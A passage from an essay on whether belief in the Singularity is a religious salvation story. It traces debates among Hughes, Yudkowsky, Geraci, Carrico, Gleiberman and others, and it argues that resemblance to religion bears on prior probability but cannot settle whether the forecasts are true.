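MIRI describes the halt as "breathing room" for strengthening international cooperation and learning how to design superhuman minds safely. The institute has not given up on superintelligence, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed it. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps through uploading, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Vinge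 had also put his hopes in amplified human intelligence.

A commenter in *New Report*, a forum thread about the agreement, complained that the agreement lacks a good exit plan. The commenter sympathized with waiting for uploads or enhanced humans, but objected that the agreement would slow ordinary safety research on current systems. The objection is serious if enhancement takes many decades, because governments would have to maintain the halt throughout. Under the draft, either founding country could leave with twelve months' notice.

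## The charge that the Singularity is a religious salvation story

Yudkowsky first expected a superintelligence to save everyone and later expected it to kill everyone. Many outsiders saw both expectations as religious and likened them to millennialism, with safe passage as a form of salvation that comes from a machine instead of God. Millennialists, named for the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, believe that a perfect age will soon replace the present one, often after a time of disaster. Many American evangelicals also expect the Rapture, in which Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind to face the disaster.

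People who call the Singularity a religious salvation story may mean that it has the same structure as one, that its believers have religious motives, or that its forecasts about machines are false. Critics can establish the first claim by comparing texts and the second by studying the believers, but they need evidence about machines to establish the third.

### An argument on the Extropians list

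Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, urged transhumanists to give up their anarcho-capitalism and let governments make new technologies safe and fair. He posted a link to the draft on the Extropians list on 6 January and asked for comments. In it he complained that Extropians usually dismissed warnings of catastrophe, and he blamed this on a "millennial apocalyptic" that they called the Singularity. He called it a "techno-Rapture" for people who loved technology but felt alienated and had little power. He thought it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it would need no collective action. In his account, it would elevate the technical elite and probably wipe out everyone else.

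Yudkowsky replied within two hours, disputing the passage sentence by sentence. Hughes had cited the scholar John Bozeman for the idea's religious roots, but Yudkowsky pointed out that Bozeman mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence for the connection. He recalled being the most worried person in one of the list's debates about runaway nanotechnology. On collective action, he asked whether Hughes thought the Singularity Institute was "knitting sweaters". He added that very few people on the lists hoped to come through the Singularity alone, and that those who did soon lost influence.

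Yudkowsky's most important objection was that believers in the Singularity gave technical reasons, so a critic had to show that those reasons were inadequate before attributing the belief to religious fervour. People had always wanted to fly and had told stories about winged angels, but that did not prevent the Wright brothers from flying. This is a good defence of the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the fervour is absent, since someone can have sound reasons for a belief and also take comfort in it. Yudkowsky's argument was weaker when he wrote that Hughes was probably wrong because the idea first caught on among scientifically literate rationalists. That judges an idea by the people who hold it, which is what he had criticised Hughes for doing.

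Hughes answered that he had millennial longings himself and saw no shame in them. He meant "millennialist" as a sociological term, not an insult, and distinguished two types. Premillennialists expect a chosen few to escape while most people perish. Postmillennialists think people must first work hard to make the world good, and Hughes put Yudkowsky among them. Yudkowsky still refused the label because the draft had used it to explain beliefs that Hughes considered false and harmful. He argued that Hughes should find another word if he meant only the hope for a better world.

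Hughes (2002) kept the references to the techno-Rapture and the Second Coming in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, published in March, but added that among millenarian movements this belief was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument". In the draft he had traced the idea's roots to the millenarian impulse. In the published version he attributed only part of its popularity to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption, which is a much safer claim because a true idea can be popular for bad reasons.

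### Buttons, spells and leaders

The Singularitarians had tried to keep religion out from the start. Under the Principle of Ultratechnology, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He used pressing a button as an example of technology and chanting a spell as an example of magic. He also excluded the idea that morality or destiny made the Singularity inevitable. Members who thought it would trigger Armageddon could say so, ideally only once, but they had to keep the two terms separate. Anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". He was strict about this because he expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies".

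The principle governs methods and vocabulary. Yudkowsky expressly accepted members with religious motives as long as their beliefs did not affect the engineering, so the principle is not evidence against the claim about motives.

In September 2000 a list member named John Grigg joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". "This is not a cult," Yudkowsky protested, and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. He referred Grigg to his Principle of Independence, under which the last Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died in a trucking accident. His position was slightly awkward, because he had founded the group and written its rule against having leaders. But whether a group is a cult depends on how its members treat one another and respond to criticism, not on whether its forecasts are correct.

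### How closely the stories match

First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* lists the obvious similarities between the two events but leaves out the differences. In its account, both happen at a definite moment, begin a new age, offer hope of defeating death, and bring peace and harmony.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more carefully. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books about robots: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he compared ancient works such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation with the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. The middle columns of the table follow Geraci, and the last column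 adds Yudkowsky's view as of 2004.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds and then die | People suffer and die, and humanity may go extinct |
| What comes next | God's kingdom, free of all evil | A virtual world of machines and uploaded minds | Whatever humanity would want if it knew more |
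| What people become | Glorified, angelic beings | Immortal software | Whatever they would choose to become |
| Why it will happen | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there inevitably | It will happen only if programmers get the AI right |

The parallel is close for Moravec and Kurzweil. It even includes the resurrection of the dead, since both men thought future minds might recreate dead people in simulation. The parallel is weaker for Yudkowsky, mainly because of the last row. Readers of Revelation could trust that God would win, but Vinge, Bostrom and the later Yudkowsky could offer no such promise because they all thought humanity might lose everything through its own mistakes.

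Dale Carrico, a teacher of aesthetic and political theory, argued that "superlative" talk about technology recasts the attributes of God in worldly terms, with omniscience becoming superintelligence, omnipotence becoming greatly extended powers and lifespans, and omnibenevolence becoming superabundance (Carrico, 2007). He thought that believers still drew their passion from the divine attributes, which they disowned.

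Michael Anissimov accepted the list and said that superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance were exactly what people needed. Carrico (2009), in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology*, replied that nobody could achieve such things. That may be true of omniscience, but Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to outdo the cleverest people, which doesn't require knowing everything. Carrico's argument works only if the transhumanists secretly mean infinite versions of these things. Lincoln Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed with Carrico that the infinite versions were nonsense but denied that transhumanism depended on them. As a Mormon transhumanist with no need to hide a religious motive, he was well placed to say so.

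### What the believers wanted

Geraci believed the resemblance arose because pervasive Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world had produced the modern belief in transcendent machines. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan. Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become buddhas. Geraci found no equivalent in Japan of the Western hope of escaping the body. This suggests that religion affects how a culture receives robots, though Japan differs from the United States in many other ways.

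Geraci's evidence about individuals is weaker. In a survey he advertised on a robotics website, 30% of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he called apocalyptic, but people can read a book without believing it. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many roboticists told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way until Apotheosis. He said he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering permanently, and that this freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country. Many religious people would recognise that relief. He also allowed that he might be a fanatic, though he promised not to be "a stupid fanatic".

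Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, thought that Extropianism did for its members what religion and Marxism do for theirs, by offering simple certainties in place of the confusion of human life. He based this largely on one friend, the programmer Sasha Chislenko, despite warning against generalising from him. Chislenko found relationships bewildering and the philosophy refreshingly clear. Goertzel's main complaint was about politics. He quoted Moravec's remark that it did not matter what people did, because robots would leave them behind "like the second stage of a rocket", and he wanted transhumanists to have more compassion. He did not reject superhuman AI, and four years later he proposed values for it.

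A poll of Extropians in early 2002 gives mixed support to Hughes's idea that believers were "relatively powerless". The notes to *The Politics of Transhumanism* report that 30% of respondents earned less than $10,000 a year, though many of these were presumably students, and that 24% earned $100,000 or more.

More recent critics have also looked for motives in money and influence. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, finds transhumanism "saturated with religious symbolism" but is more interested in what the symbolism achieves. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and Gleiberman calls their movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In her account, transhumanists learned to talk about safety and existential risk instead of paradise, which won funding and political attention for the same technologies. She cites Hughes's 2002 advice to stress safety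 and fairness, and the continuity of people and goals since the 1990s.

Her account explains why a frightening story might attract donors, but it risks treating both enthusiasm and alarm as advertising. Vinge was already writing about human extinction in 1993, so the fear was not a later addition. MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt is also hard to see as promotion, even though the institute still hopes for superintelligence eventually.

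The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader charge in 2024. They grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the pursuit of human-level AI back through them to twentieth-century eugenics. Although Hughes had himself called the Singularity a techno-Rapture, he had already objected to the acronym in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. They compared the acronym to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored the left-wing tradition of futurism.

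### Whether the forecasts are false

In 2010 Geraci wrote that the promises mattered "whether or not they are plausible", and he did not judge the forecasts themselves. He later went further in *Engineering Prophecies*, arguing that the parallels with religion "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines" because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true.

A long record of failed salvation visions is a fair reason for initial doubt, but the Singularity's resemblance to religion affects only the starting probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 198 such visions have failed and none has succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next vision a 1 in 200 chance of being true. If someone then finds evidence that is 1,000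 times more likely if the vision is true than if it is false, the chance rises to about 83%. Evidence that is only ten times more likely raises it to about 5%.

The record of failed prophecies is also misleading about disasters, because nobody would have survived to record that a prophecy of human extinction had come true. Past failures are therefore weaker evidence against warnings of extinction than against promises of paradise.

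True theories can resemble religious stories too. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Lemaître had an obvious reason to want it to be true, although he insisted that his physics had nothing to do with his faith. Most astronomers accepted the Big Bang after 1965, when radio astronomers detected the radiation it had left behind.

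A commenter called "Utilitarian" made the same point on Carrico's blog, arguing that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so their motives cannot show which treatment works. Another commenter replied that nobody inside the movement was examining the substance impartially, and recalled a man in the Singularity Institute's circle who believed he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. Utilitarian agreed that a lone amateur had practically no chance of destroying the world, and offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers. The offer was a sensible answer, because outsiders can check an argument even if insiders are too devoted to.

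Carrico refused to discuss feasibility or dates until the believers could show that they knew what "intelligent" meant. But he also put the chance of anyone deliberately building a superintelligence close to zero, which now looks much too low. The AI Futures Project, for example, now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Nobody has yet uploaded a person or built Drexler's desktop factory. All these predictions belonged to the same salvation story, so their resemblance to religion did not show which of them to believe.

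Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, combined both kinds of criticism in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that technology billionaires have an ideology of salvation that excuses their pursuit of endless growth. He also questioned their plans on scientific grounds, noting for example that Mars is hostile to human life and that exponential trends tend to stop. Whether these scientific objections are sound does not depend on whether the billionaires are interested in salvation.

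The religious comparison can still help people look for mistakes. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) quotes a later abstract in which Hughes warns that millennial thinking can lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, or to become fatalistic. Yudkowsky later found an error of this kind in his early plans, which assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. A critic who knew the history of religion might have distrusted that assumption by 1999, but to show that it was wrong, someone had to explain how a very intelligent machine could pursue a worthless goal, as Bostrom had done with his park benches.
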